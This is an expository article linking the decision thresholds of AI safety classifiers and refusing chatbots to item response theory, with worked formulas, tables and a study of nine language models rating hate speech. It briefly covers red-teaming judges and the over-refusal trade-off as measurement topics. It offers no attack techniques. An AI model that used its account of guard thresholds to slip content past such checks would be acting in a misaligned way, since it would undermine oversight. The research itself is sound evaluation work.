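# Decision thresholds of safety classifiers as item parameters in item response theory

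## Safety classifiers, thresholds and item response theory

A safety classifier is a program that decides whether a text is harmful. Companies that run chatbots use safety classifiers to check both what the user asks and what the language model replies. The classifier usually gives each text a score and flags the text if the score reaches a fixed value, called the threshold.

Psychologists and statisticians developed item response theory for educational testing in the 1950s and 1960s, and large examinations such as the GRE, the American admission test for graduate schools, use it today. The theory places each exam question on a scale of ability, at the point where a candidate is as likely to pass as to fail. A second number describes how sharply the odds change around that point. A classifier's threshold also marks a point where the outcome changes, so it resembles a question's position on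 the ability scale, though how closely depends on what makes the decision.

### Guards, refusing models and judges

A guard classifier is a separate model used only to label prompts or responses as safe or harmful. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built Llama Guard, an early and much-copied example, by training a seven-billion-parameter language model on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The guard receives a written list of forbidden categories and the conversation, and answers "safe" or "unsafe". It has an explicit score, and its operator can choose the threshold.

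A chatbot that declines a request is also classifying text, but its reply doesn't show a score or a threshold. Its false alarms are called over-refusals, in which it declines a benign request, often because the request looks like a harmful one. There is some evidence that models differ in something like a hidden threshold. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, compared 134 language models and found that those better at refusing harmful requests were worse at answering benign requests that merely look harmful. For two of their tests of harmful requests, the correlations with the over-refusal test were between −0.77 and −0.67. Strongly negative correlations are what we would expect from models with roughly similar judgment and different thresholds, whereas the correlations should be positive if models differed mainly in how well they distinguish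 harmful requests from benign ones.

Researchers who attack a model on purpose, a practice known as red teaming, need a judge to decide which of the thousands of responses count as harmful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers: 39 used a classifier as the judge, 35 a prompted language model and 14 a search for refusal phrases, sometimes in combination. They then ran eight such judges on the same 1,040 responses. All eight rejected 918 as failed attacks and accepted 10 as successes. They disagreed on the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that a human annotator had counted as harmful.

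The judge is easy to forget because it takes no part in the conversation, but it assigns the zeros and ones used in statistical studies of refusal, so the data include its mistakes. Wan and colleagues tried one commercial moderation service that flagged 34 responses from one model that the annotator had passed. The model had refused in 32 of these cases, and most of the requests were for bombs or weapons. The service processed only the responses, without the requests, and the refusals mentioned bombs.

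### From logits to a verdict

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Before each token it computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token it could write next, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, set out how a guard's score follows from this. Take the logits z of just two candidates for the first output token, "safe" and "unsafe":

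p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

The guard flags the text if p(unsafe) is at least the threshold τ. For example, logits of 2 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe" give a p(unsafe) of 0.73, so the guard flags the text at a threshold of 0.5 or 0.7 but not at 0.8.

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(z_unsafe) gives p = σ(z_unsafe − z_safe), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, so p depends only on the difference between the two logits. Statisticians use "logit" to mean the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and the log-odds of "unsafe" are exactly this difference. A threshold of 0.5 on the probability is therefore a threshold of 0 on the difference, and thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 become about −0.85 and +0.85.

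Many guards output only a label by default, which amounts to a threshold fixed in advance. *TWGuard* (2026), a guard for Taiwanese usage, had to recover a graded score from the probability of the first token. The way the score is computed is also partly a convention. *Granite Guardian* (2024) answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a text is risky, and its score adds up the probability of every likely token that contains either word, so that variants in spelling and capitals count together. This method does not suit every guard. Qwen3Guard writes its verdict inside a structured line of text, and Wang and Li argue that its first-token probabilities are meaningless for this purpose. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a third label, "controversial", which the operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

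Newer guards score a response at every token while the model is still writing it, so they need a rule to turn the series of scores into one verdict. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) points out that a single threshold reacts to isolated spikes, while a rule that waits for a long run of high scores can never catch a short harmful answer. Its rule flags a response when one token scores very high or two consecutive tokens score above a lower threshold. *PGuard* (2026) sets separate thresholds for each category of harm, for prompts and responses, and for inputs with and without images. A guard in use today may well have several thresholds rather than one.

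### False alarms and misses

A guard errs when it flags a benign text (a false alarm) or passes a harmful one (a miss). Lowering the threshold flags more texts of both kinds, so misses fall and false alarms rise; raising it does the reverse. *Self-ReSET* (2026) shows this trade-off on 2,935 pieces of model reasoning, using a stronger language model's labels as ground truth. The guard called a piece unsafe after a set number of consecutive flags. Raising that number from two to five cut false alarms from 104 to 81 but increased misses from 904 to 990, nearly four new misses for each false alarm avoided. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which can't be determined from the classifier's statistics. For this reason, *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for Bangla, has two thresholds, 0.43 for its experiments and 0.35 for operators who would rather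 catch more harmful texts.

Published comparisons often omit the choice of threshold. Inan and colleagues, for example, report the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, recall is the share of harmful texts that the guard flags, and the curve plots precision against recall at every possible threshold. The area is suitable for comparing two guards, but a guard with an excellent area can still have a poorly chosen threshold.

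How much a threshold matters depends on how many texts score near it. Wan and colleagues changed only the cutoff of a judge that grades responses from 1 to 5. Counting grades of 3 and above as successful attacks gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. For another judge, which grades from 0 to 10, the rate barely changed (5.6% to 6.2%), because almost all its grades were near one end of the scale or the other. Error rates can also change when the threshold stays the same but the texts differ. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports false alarms on 1.50% of the benign chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and on 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. The harder questions look more like the texts the classifier is meant to flag. Larger classifiers raised fewer false alarms at the same level of protection. A change of threshold can't do this, because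 it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, so reducing both requires a better score.

A guard is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about seven in ten texts scored 0.7 are harmful. A guard can rank texts well without being calibrated.

### The two-parameter model

Item response theory starts from a table with one row per test-taker and one column per question, holding a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one. An ordinary exam mark adds up the row. The theory instead supposes that each test-taker has a position θ (theta) on a scale that nobody can observe directly, usually set so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation 1. Each question, or item, has properties on the same scale. In the two-parameter model (2PL) the probability of a right answer is

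P(θ) = σ(a(θ − b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's location, the value of θ at which P is one half. For an exam question, b is the difficulty. The discrimination, a, determines how sharply P changes around b. The model assumes that one scale is enough and that, among test-takers with the same θ, answers to different items are statistically independent. The stricter Rasch model gives every item the same discrimination. Fitting the model means finding the values of a, b and θ that best account for the table.

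The item characteristic curve plots P against θ and is S-shaped. Its slope at any point is aP(1 − P), which is largest when P = 1/2. This occurs at θ = b, where the slope is a/4.

The same product governs how much an answer can teach. If a candidate is almost certain to pass an item, watching the candidate pass it reveals next to nothing. Fisher information makes this exact. For a yes-or-no outcome it is the square of the slope divided by the variance of the outcome, P(1 − P), which leaves

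I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

Item information also peaks at θ = b, where it equals a²/4. Information adds up over items, and the standard error of an estimated θ is roughly one over the square root of the total. Two invented items show how the parameters work together. Item A has a = 1 and b = 0, while item B is harder and more discriminating, with a = 2 and b = 1.

| θ | P, item A | Information, item A | P, item B | Information, item B |
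|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In the middle row, a test-taker at θ = 0 has a 50% chance of passing item A and will probably fail item B. Item B still carries more information, because its discrimination is higher and information depends on the square of discrimination. When discriminations are equal, the item with the most uncertain outcome is always the most informative, but this isn't necessarily true when they differ. P is therefore the value to use for finding undecided cases, and I for building a short, precise test.

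Discrimination also sets the width of the indecision region, the range of θ in which neither outcome is clearly more probable. If the region is defined by a probability between 0.25 and 0.75 over test-takers at the same θ, it extends 1.10/a on either side of b. It runs from −1.10 to 1.10 for item A and from 0.45 to 1.55 for item B.

Researchers have already applied item response theory to AI safety by treating language models as the test-takers, test prompts as the items and a safe response as the right answer. In this setup, θ is a language model's safety ability. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) explains that a high b means even fairly safe models tend to respond unsafely to the prompt.

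### Three meanings of uncertainty

The guard's score and the 2PL both use the logistic function of a difference, but the results mean different things. The guard flags a text that scores 0.5 if the threshold is 0.5 and passes it if the threshold is 0.7. Repeating the test doesn't change the decision as long as the score stays the same, so the score is not the probability that the text will be flagged. In item response theory, P is a frequency, and what that frequency is taken over varies in safety work.

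The respondents can be repeated runs of one model. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and a number called the temperature sets how random the choice is. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four fairly small models on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the prompts drew different verdicts (refusal, partial compliance, full compliance) under different settings. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token, 5 to 12% of prompts changed verdict between seeds. Larsen attributes this to rounding effects in the hardware and inconsistent verdicts from the judge, so not all of the variation comes from the models being tested.

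The frequency can also be measured across different models, even if each model always responds to a prompt the same way. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) found that 509 of 6,000 prompts led at least one of seven models to a harmful response, but only 18 did so for all seven. Forty-three prompts drew harmful responses from all three models in Google's Gemma family and from no others. Judges also disagree, and the seven in *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) had an agreement of 0.232 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity. Some of this disagreement may come from different thresholds. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), Llama Guard identified 252 cases where safety training had turned an unsafe response into a safe one, but a second judge confirmed only 146. Manual inspection suggested that the second judge differed mainly in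 requiring stronger evidence to label the original response unsafe.

People also disagree about the right label. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators rechecked prompts from a widely used safety dataset. They upheld 72.5% of the original labels, changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and changed 12.3% from harmful to safe. In the partial-generation study, the automatic judge agreed with one annotator more closely than the two annotators agreed with each other. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) traces such disagreement to mistakes in carrying out the task, ambiguity in the policy and real differences in values. More runs or more models will not remove the disagreement that comes from ambiguity or differences in values.

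Studies can mistake variation between runs for inconsistency across wordings. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently a judge rates the same response when it is translated or paraphrased, separately from agreement between judges. But they left each judge at its default temperature, so some of the inconsistency they found across wordings could be variation between runs.

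The confusion affects how fitted probabilities are interpreted in item response theory. Suppose ten models of equal safety ability are given one prompt. Five might always refuse it and five always answer it, or all ten might refuse it half the time. With one response from each model, both situations can yield the same column of zeros and ones, and so the same fitted b. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response per model and prompt, at temperature zero. A probability of one half in their fits means that models of a given ability split over the prompt, without showing that any single model's response would vary.

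The choice of what counts as an item and what counts as a candidate matters just as much. In their work, b belongs to the prompt, and any hidden threshold a chatbot has becomes part of its θ. If a guard is the item and texts are the candidates, b resembles the guard's own threshold. Either way, if a separate judge supplies the labels, its cutoff also affects the fitted locations. A fitted b can therefore show where a safety system is undecided only after someone specifies which quantity in that system b represents.

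## The classifier as the item and the text as the respondent

Suppose twenty safety classifiers label the same thousand texts. Their flags form a table with one row per text and one column per classifier, like a table of exam results with texts as the candidates and classifiers as the questions. Here θ is a text's harm level, and a classifier's location b is the harm level at which it is equally likely to flag or pass a text. A chatbot can also serve as an item if a refusal counts as a flag.

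Kandanaarachchi (2021), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Ensembles using Item Response Theory*, used the same arrangement to look for unusual records, such as fraudulent card payments. Observations were the respondents, seven detection methods were the items, and θ measured how anomalous an observation was. Kandanaarachchi interprets a detector's location as its "anomalousness threshold". Fitting the model didn't require knowing which observations were truly anomalous. Kandanaarachchi compared seven ways to combine the detectors on more than 11,000 datasets where the anomalies were known. The fitted θ was the best more often than any other method, in 29% or 33% of cases depending on the detectors' settings.

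The table has to record each guard's verdict, not whether the verdict was correct. *Comprehensive Algorithm Portfolio Evaluation using Item Response Theory* (Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles, 2023) also treats algorithms as items, but it records how well each algorithm performed on each dataset, so its θ measures how easy a dataset is. If we scored guards this way, a bomb recipe and a cake recipe would both get a high θ, because nearly every guard labels both correctly.

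### From a score to a and b

Take a guard whose score rises in a straight line with harm level, apart from some noise:

score = c + kθ + ε

Here c is the average score of a text with θ = 0, k is the rise in score per unit of harm, and ε is noise from a logistic distribution with scale s. (The logistic distribution looks much like the normal one, and its cumulative curve is the function σ.) The score should be in log-odds, since a probability can't keep rising in a straight line. The guard flags the text if the score is at least t, which happens when ε is at least t − c − kθ. Because the distribution is symmetric around zero, the probability of this is

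P(flag | θ) = σ((c + kθ − t)/s) = σ((k/s)(θ − (t − c)/k))

This is the 2PL, with

a = k/s and b = (t − c)/k

The equivalence is well known in psychometrics. *Bridging Item Response Theory and Factor Analysis* (Pavlech and Martinková, 2024) gives the factor-analysis version, where a hidden continuous score depends linearly on θ and the observed answer shows only whether the score passed a threshold.

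The threshold t appears in b but not in a, so raising it by one unit raises b by 1/k and leaves the discrimination unchanged. But b also depends on c and k. A guard that gives low scores to everything can therefore have the same b as a guard with a high threshold, and the two can't be distinguished using the flags alone.

The indecision region extends 1.10/a on either side of b, where 1.10 is ln 3, so it is 2 ln 3 / a wide. Two invented guards show what this means:

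| Guard | c | k | s | t | a | b | Region where P is 0.25 to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.05 to 1.05 |
| A, higher threshold | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.45 to 1.55 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −2.20 to 2.20 |

The region is about 1.1 wide for guard A at either threshold and 4.4 for guard B. If harm levels are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, 37% of texts fall in A's region at the lower threshold and 27% at the higher one. The share drops because the higher threshold moves the region to a part of the scale with fewer texts, not because A has become more decisive. B's region contains 97% of texts.

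None of this would be visible in the scores. Both guards have the same noise, so both regions are 2.2 wide in units of score, although B's region spans four times as large a difference in harm. Raising the threshold from a probability of 0.5 to 0.7 adds 0.85 in log-odds for either guard, but this moves b by 0.42 for A and by 1.7 for B.

### What the probability means for a deterministic guard

If a guard gives a text the same score on every run, ε comes from the text rather than from randomness inside the guard. It stands for everything about the text that affects the score but not the harm level, such as its topic, length, language or a suspicious word. At θ = b, the guard flags half of the texts with that harm level, and it flags the same half on every run.

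The original definition of the model allows for this. Allan Birnbaum's 1968 chapter *Some Latent Trait Models*, which introduced the 2PL, defines the probability for "a randomly selected examinee of given ability". Holland (1990) contrasts this random-sampling interpretation with a "stochastic subject" interpretation, in which the probability describes a single person whose answer is itself random. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, consider the random-sampling interpretation more widely accepted. It is also the only one that makes sense for a deterministic guard.

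This approach relies on the assumption that guards' verdicts are independent among texts with the same θ. Two guards trained from the same base model may both wrongly flag a question about stopping a computer process because it contains the word "kill". The fit can't distinguish such shared false alarms from agreement about harm. If most of the guards share this tendency, θ will partly measure it.

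One of Kandanaarachchi's examples shows how this could go wrong. Three of the seven detectors gave scores of 0.98 or more, out of 1, to a point that was not an anomaly. The fitted θ for that point was still low, as it should have been, because those three detectors had little weight in the fit. Their discriminations were between 0.3 and 1.1, compared with 6.2 and 14.0 for two of the others. But the fit gives little weight to detectors that agree poorly with the rest, so if four of seven guards shared a mistake, it would discount the three good ones.

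### How many guards it takes, and what fixes the scale

With one guard, the table gives only the share of texts flagged, which is not enough to determine both a and b. Two guards produce four patterns of verdicts, whose shares must add up to one, so there are three free numbers for four parameters. Three guards give seven free numbers for six parameters. Without outside information, we therefore need at least three guards, and this assumes we know the shape of the distribution of θ.

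Even if someone had already sorted the texts into groups of equal harm, testing the model would take at least two items. *Some Latent Trait Models* points out that, for a single item, any rising curve would still be acceptable, because choosing the curve merely defines the scale.

Estimating the harm level of an individual text precisely takes many more guards. At θ = 0.5, guard A contributes information of 1.0 and guard B only 0.06, so the standard error is 0.97, almost as large as the standard deviation of harm levels. Twenty guards like A would reduce it to 0.22, if their errors really were independent. Because good guards are scarcer than texts, this arrangement is better suited to studying guards than to measuring texts.

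The scale has no natural zero or unit. If we replace θ with m + hθ, b with m + hb and a with a/h, every probability stays the same. With m = 1 and h = 2, for example, guard A's parameters become a = 1 and b = 2, but it behaves as before. *Estimation Methods for Item Factor Analysis* (Chen and Zhang, 2020) gives the usual remedy of setting the mean of θ to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. This ties the scale to the texts in the study. If another study uses texts that are one unit more harmful on average, every guard's b will be one unit lower, although no guard has changed.

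The direction of the scale is also arbitrary, since reversing the signs of θ, a and b leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Once the researcher has chosen higher θ to mean worse text, a negative value of a means that a guard flags milder texts more often than worse ones. Exam designers usually rewrite or drop such items. Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles keep them, because it is useful to know that an algorithm behaves this way.

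To compare b between studies, researchers need anchors, which are texts or items whose positions they hold fixed. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, did this for language models that rate hate speech. They used 50,070 comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten survey questions, ranging from disrespect to calls for genocide. They kept the comments' positions and the questions' difficulties at the values fitted to the human ratings, and fitted the language models' parameters on that scale. Where they fitted people and models separately, they aligned the two scales by adding a constant that gave the question about sentiment the same difficulty on both. A constant is enough in a Rasch model because equal discriminations already fix the unit, but the 2PL also needs a multiplying factor.

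### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of perception, has long separated the same two properties. An observer reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Let H be the share of harmful texts that a guard flags and F the share of benign texts that it flags, and let z convert a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. The sensitivity d′ and the criterion c′ (usually written c, which already has another meaning here) are

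d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c′ = −½(z(H) + z(F))

A positive criterion means that the guard is slow to flag. To see the link with the 2PL, replace z by the log-odds and suppose that all benign texts have harm level θ₀ and all harmful ones θ₁. Then

sensitivity = a(θ₁ − θ₀)

criterion = a(b − (θ₀ + θ₁)/2)

With benign texts at −1 and harmful texts at 1, guard A flags 73% of the harmful texts and 4.7% of the benign ones, so its sensitivity is 4 and its criterion is 1. At the higher threshold it flags 50% and 1.8%, so its sensitivity is still 4 but its criterion rises to 2. Guard B flags 62% of the harmful texts and 38% of the benign ones. Its criterion is 0, which is neutral, but its sensitivity is only 1, so it is much worse than A at telling harmful texts from benign ones.

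In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked models to predict their own refusals. Llama 3.1 405B had a higher sensitivity than GPT-5.2 (3.29 against 2.40) but was right less often (80.0% against 88.9%) because it predicted refusal far too readily.

To use signal detection theory, we must know beforehand which texts are harmful, whereas item response theory lets us infer how harmful they are from the pattern of verdicts. DeCarlo (2010) combined the two in *Studies of a Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Constructed Response Scoring*, building a signal detection model into a hierarchical model of the people who mark written exam answers.

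A criterion calculated from yes-or-no labels depends on the benchmark's mix of examples. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, a study of when language models classify a tool as worth using. For example, a humidifier helps a dry room but harms a damp one, so a rule can calculate how much closer the tool brings the room to normal. The resulting scale runs from −3 to 3, with the boundary between "yes" and "no" at zero. They fitted σ(a(ΔU − τ)) to the answers of 44 open models, where ΔU is the evidence calculated by the rule and τ is the criterion. This is the role-reversed 2PL with θ known in advance and τ in place of b.

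Their τ correlated almost perfectly (0.999) with the ordinary criterion divided by sensitivity. This is expected from the formulas above, because that division leaves only b's distance from the midpoint, in units of θ₁ − θ₀. Two 24-billion-parameter releases of the same Mistral model had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10.

Dong and colleagues also moved the criterion. Adding a vector to a Mistral model's internal activations raised the share of test cases in which it called a tool from 37% to 55%. When they trained each of four models to imitate its own altered version, the criterion moved but sensitivity did not change significantly. This is about as close as a chatbot comes to having a threshold an operator can set, though the decisions were about tool use rather than harm.

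The study also gives reasons for caution about the logistic curve. The share of "yes" answers jumped between −1 and 0 and was flat on either side, so the models responded to the sign of the evidence, not its size. In 9 of the 21 models with the best-determined criteria, the fitted curve crosses one half at τ, but the observed share never reached one half. Anyone who reports a guard's b should therefore check the actual share of flags around that value.

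Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found another departure from the simple model. Three language models answered factual questions in 168,000 trials, and the probability each model gave its own answer served as the evidence. In all 42 conditions, the evidence varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones. If guards' scores similarly vary more for harmful texts, one noise scale s won't fit the whole range, and a single discrimination parameter a will be too steep in some places and too shallow in others. Cacioli also found that changing the temperature changed both sensitivity and criterion, so it is a poor substitute for moving a threshold when researchers study chatbots.

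### More than two labels

The graded response model covers guards like Qwen3Guard, with its middle label "controversial", by cutting the same noisy score at two thresholds instead of one, a derivation that *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models* (2019) sets out for any number of ordered labels. The guard then has one discrimination and two locations:

P(controversial or unsafe) = σ(a(θ − b₁))

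P(unsafe) = σ(a(θ − b₂))

The probability of "controversial" is the probability of "controversial" or "unsafe" minus the probability of "unsafe". Qwen3Guard's strict mode counts controversial texts as unsafe, so its location is b₁, while the location for its loose mode is b₂.

With a = 2, b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 1, the guard labels 46% of texts halfway between the two locations "controversial", 27% "safe" and 27% "unsafe". With a = 0.5 and the same locations, it labels only 12% of texts at the halfway point "controversial". "Controversial" is the most probable label somewhere on the scale only if b₂ − b₁ is more than 2 ln 2 / a, or about 1.4/a. For a guard with low discrimination, it may therefore never be the most likely label, even for borderline texts, so it shouldn't be treated as a direct marker of where such a guard is undecided.

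Rasch studies of raters generally use a related model that compares each grade with the next one down. Its thresholds can come out in the wrong order, which can't happen in the graded response model.

### Prompts as items instead

Most work on AI safety with item response theory uses the arrangement from the previous section, with prompts as the items. The same symbols then describe different things:

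| | Prompts as items | Classifiers as items |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent | language model | text |
| θ | safety ability | harm level |
| An entry of 1 | safe response | flag or refusal |
| b belongs to | the prompt | the classifier |
| a shows | how sharply the prompt separates models | how sharply the classifier separates texts |
| P = 1/2 means | models of equal ability split over the prompt | the classifier splits texts of equal harm |

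In a Rasch model of a table of refusals, P depends only on a text's position minus a chatbot's position, so swapping items and respondents changes only the signs. In the 2PL the choice of items matters, because the discrimination parameter a belongs to the items. If prompts are the items, some can separate chatbots more sharply than others, but all chatbots have the same sharpness. Treating classifiers as the items lets guards A and B have different discriminations, which we need to say that one has a wider indecision region than the other.

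### Whether harm has one dimension

The most serious objection is that harm isn't a single quantity. Bomb instructions, racial slurs and encouragement to self-harm don't obviously belong on one scale. If a guard has a low threshold for slurs and a high one for fraud, its fitted b will fall between them and may describe neither. Its fitted a will also be too low, because the model treats the effect of topic as noise. The guard would seem to have a wide indecision region even though its threshold is sharp within each topic.

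There is some evidence that this happens, though most of it is indirect. PGuard's separate thresholds for each category suggest that its designers didn't find one enough. In Gondil's study, two Claude models correctly predicted their own responses to hate-speech requests at least 98.9% of the time, while GPT-5.2 did so 82.2% of the time, its lowest rate on any topic. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem with ratings of news summaries, which don't concern harm. Its model gave a severity to each rater and to each quality, such as coherence or factual consistency. Even after this adjustment, 75% of the consistency ratings counted as hard for language models and 51% for people, compared with 35% and 57% for coherence. A single severity per quality, shared by all raters, didn't capture the differences. Factor analyses of safety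 benchmarks address the question for harm itself, with prompts as the items.

The cheapest reply is to study one kind of harm at a time. Sachdeva and Boudol's scale covers only hate speech, where an ordering from disrespect to calls for genocide is at least plausible. The more ambitious reply is to give each text several harm levels. In the multidimensional 2PL, as Chen and colleagues present it,

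P = σ(d + a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + a_Kθ_K)

where K is the number of dimensions and d sets the guard's general readiness to flag. The guard no longer has a single location. With two dimensions, P is one half along a line. For a guard with d = −1, a₁ = 2 for violence and a₂ = 0.5 for fraud, a text with θ₂ = 0 reaches one half at a violence level of 0.5, but a text with θ₂ = 2 reaches it at 0. The formula adds the harms together, so moderate levels of both can be enough for a flag. A policy that forbids each category separately works differently, and a guard that follows such a policy closely may not fit this model either.

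With six dimensions instead of one, ten guards have 70 parameters instead of 20, plus 15 correlations between the dimensions. The axes can also rotate without changing any probability, and a rotated "violence" axis might be a mixture of violence and fraud. Researchers usually prevent this by specifying beforehand which items measure which dimensions, in a table with enough zeros to fix the axes. General-purpose guards respond to every category, so the table has no zeros for their overall verdicts. Researchers could instead treat each guard's verdict on each category as a separate item, but only if the guards report matching categories.

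Even then, each dimension has its own arbitrary zero and unit. A guard with a location of 0.5 for violence and 1 for fraud isn't necessarily more lenient about fraud, because that comparison requires deciding how much fraud is as bad as a given amount of violence. Guards can still be compared with each other within a category. If one guard has a lower location than another for violence and a higher one for fraud, it is stricter about violence and more lenient about fraud, whatever units we choose.

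## Measured severity of language models as hate-speech raters

The closest empirical test of this idea is *Rating the Raters*, which Sachdeva and Boudol published in August 2026. They asked nine language models to rate social media comments and measured how readily each model chose the more hateful answers, on a scale that human ratings had already fixed. Each model corresponds to a classifier in the previous section, and its severity corresponds to the classifier's location.

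### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues introduced the scale in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (2020). They objected to sorting comments into "hate speech" and everything else, which they compared to a weather forecast with only two values, hot and cold. A yes-or-no label also builds one threshold into the data, and the data lose most of their usefulness if that threshold later changes. With a continuous scale, a platform could set several thresholds and respond differently at each.

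They collected English comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit between March and August 2019. They estimated that hate speech makes up less than 1% of online comments, so they used preliminary classifiers to find likely examples and sampled those more heavily. They then recruited 11,143 raters in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to rate the finished corpus of 50,070 comments.

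The raters answered ten questions about each comment that mentioned an identity group. Nine had five possible answers and covered sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, dehumanization, violence, genocide, whether the comment attacked or defended the group, and whether it called the group inferior. The tenth asked whether the comment was hate speech, with the answers "yes", "no" and "unclear". Separate questions let a rater call a comment insulting without having to decide whether it is hate speech.

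Each person received 26 comments. Six came from a reference set of 70, which the researchers picked by hand to represent seven levels between supportive speech and calls for genocide. The other 20 overlapped with other people's batches, so that each comment went to four raters. Measuring severity requires this overlap, because someone who gives low ratings throughout may be a severe rater or may have received mild comments, and we can only tell which if other people rated the same comments.

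The team excluded raters who answered erratically, finished too quickly or failed to notice obvious target groups, which left 8,472 raters and 39,565 comments (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022, *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*).

### The many-facet Rasch model

An ordinary Rasch model has two kinds of parameter, one for respondents and one for items. The many-facet version adds one for raters. It describes how a rater chooses between neighbouring answers. If p_k is the probability of answer k, and higher answers are more hateful, then

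ln(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here θ is the comment's harm level and δ is the question's difficulty, which is high if only very hateful comments get a high rating on that question. Kennedy and colleagues found difficulties from −2.62 for sentiment to 3.11 for genocide, with the overall hate-speech question at 0.86.

The rater's severity is α, which is unrelated to the discrimination a. The formula subtracts α, so a more severe rater gives lower ratings. The term "severity" comes from exam marking, where a severe marker gives low marks. It can be confusing with hate speech, because a more severe rater rates comments as less hateful.

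The last term, τ_k, is the threshold between answers k − 1 and k. It allows the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" to be larger or smaller than the other steps.

A yes-or-no question has only one step, which δ can absorb, so the formula becomes

P(yes) = σ(θ − (δ + α))

This is the 2PL with discrimination 1 and location δ + α. For a hypothetical comment with θ = 1 and a question with δ = 0.5, a rater with severity 0 answers "yes" with probability 0.62, and a rater with severity 1 answers "yes" with probability 0.38.

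Kennedy and colleagues avoided the 2PL. If questions differ in discrimination, their curves cross, so one question can be harder than another for mild comments and easier for extreme ones. Equal discriminations rule this out and let the researchers separate the effects of comments, questions and raters. The assumption seems reasonable for these ten questions, whose estimated discriminations were all between 0.87 and 1.12.

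The measurement model has no parameter for how sharply a rater distinguishes between comments, which is a problem for our purposes. It gives every rater an indecision region of the same width on a given yes-or-no question. A rater who answers haphazardly shows up only in a separate check called infit, which compares the rater's unexpected answers with the amount of randomness the measurement model predicts. The expected infit is 1, and Kennedy and colleagues removed people with values above 1.9 or below 0.37. The severities can therefore show where a language model switches from one answer to the other, but not how gradually it does so.

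### Nine models on the human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol gave each model all the survey questions in one prompt, in their original wording, and collected its ratings of the 70 reference comments. They fixed the comment and question parameters at the values estimated from human ratings, so only the models' severities and the thresholds τ could vary.

All nine models were less severe than the median human, so they flag more readily. The table lists their severities next to their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general capability. The last column, calculated from the severities, gives each model's chance of answering "yes" to a yes-or-no question about a comment at the harm level where GPT-5.4's chance is 50%.

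| Model | Capability index | Severity | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9 | −0.18 | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | −0.26 | 52% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 41.9 | −0.40 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.8 | −0.43 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.5 | −0.49 | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | −0.54 | 59% |
| Grok 4.1 | 38.6 | −0.71 | 63% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3 | −0.76 | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.5 | −1.27 | 75% |

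GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B differ in severity by 1.09, so Llama's odds of flagging a comment are e^1.09, or about 3, times GPT-5.4's. The difference in probability depends on the comment. Llama has a 25% chance of flagging a comment that GPT-5.4 has a 10% chance of flagging, and a 96% chance when GPT-5.4's is 90%. Each probability is taken over comments with the same harm level and includes any randomness in the models' answers.

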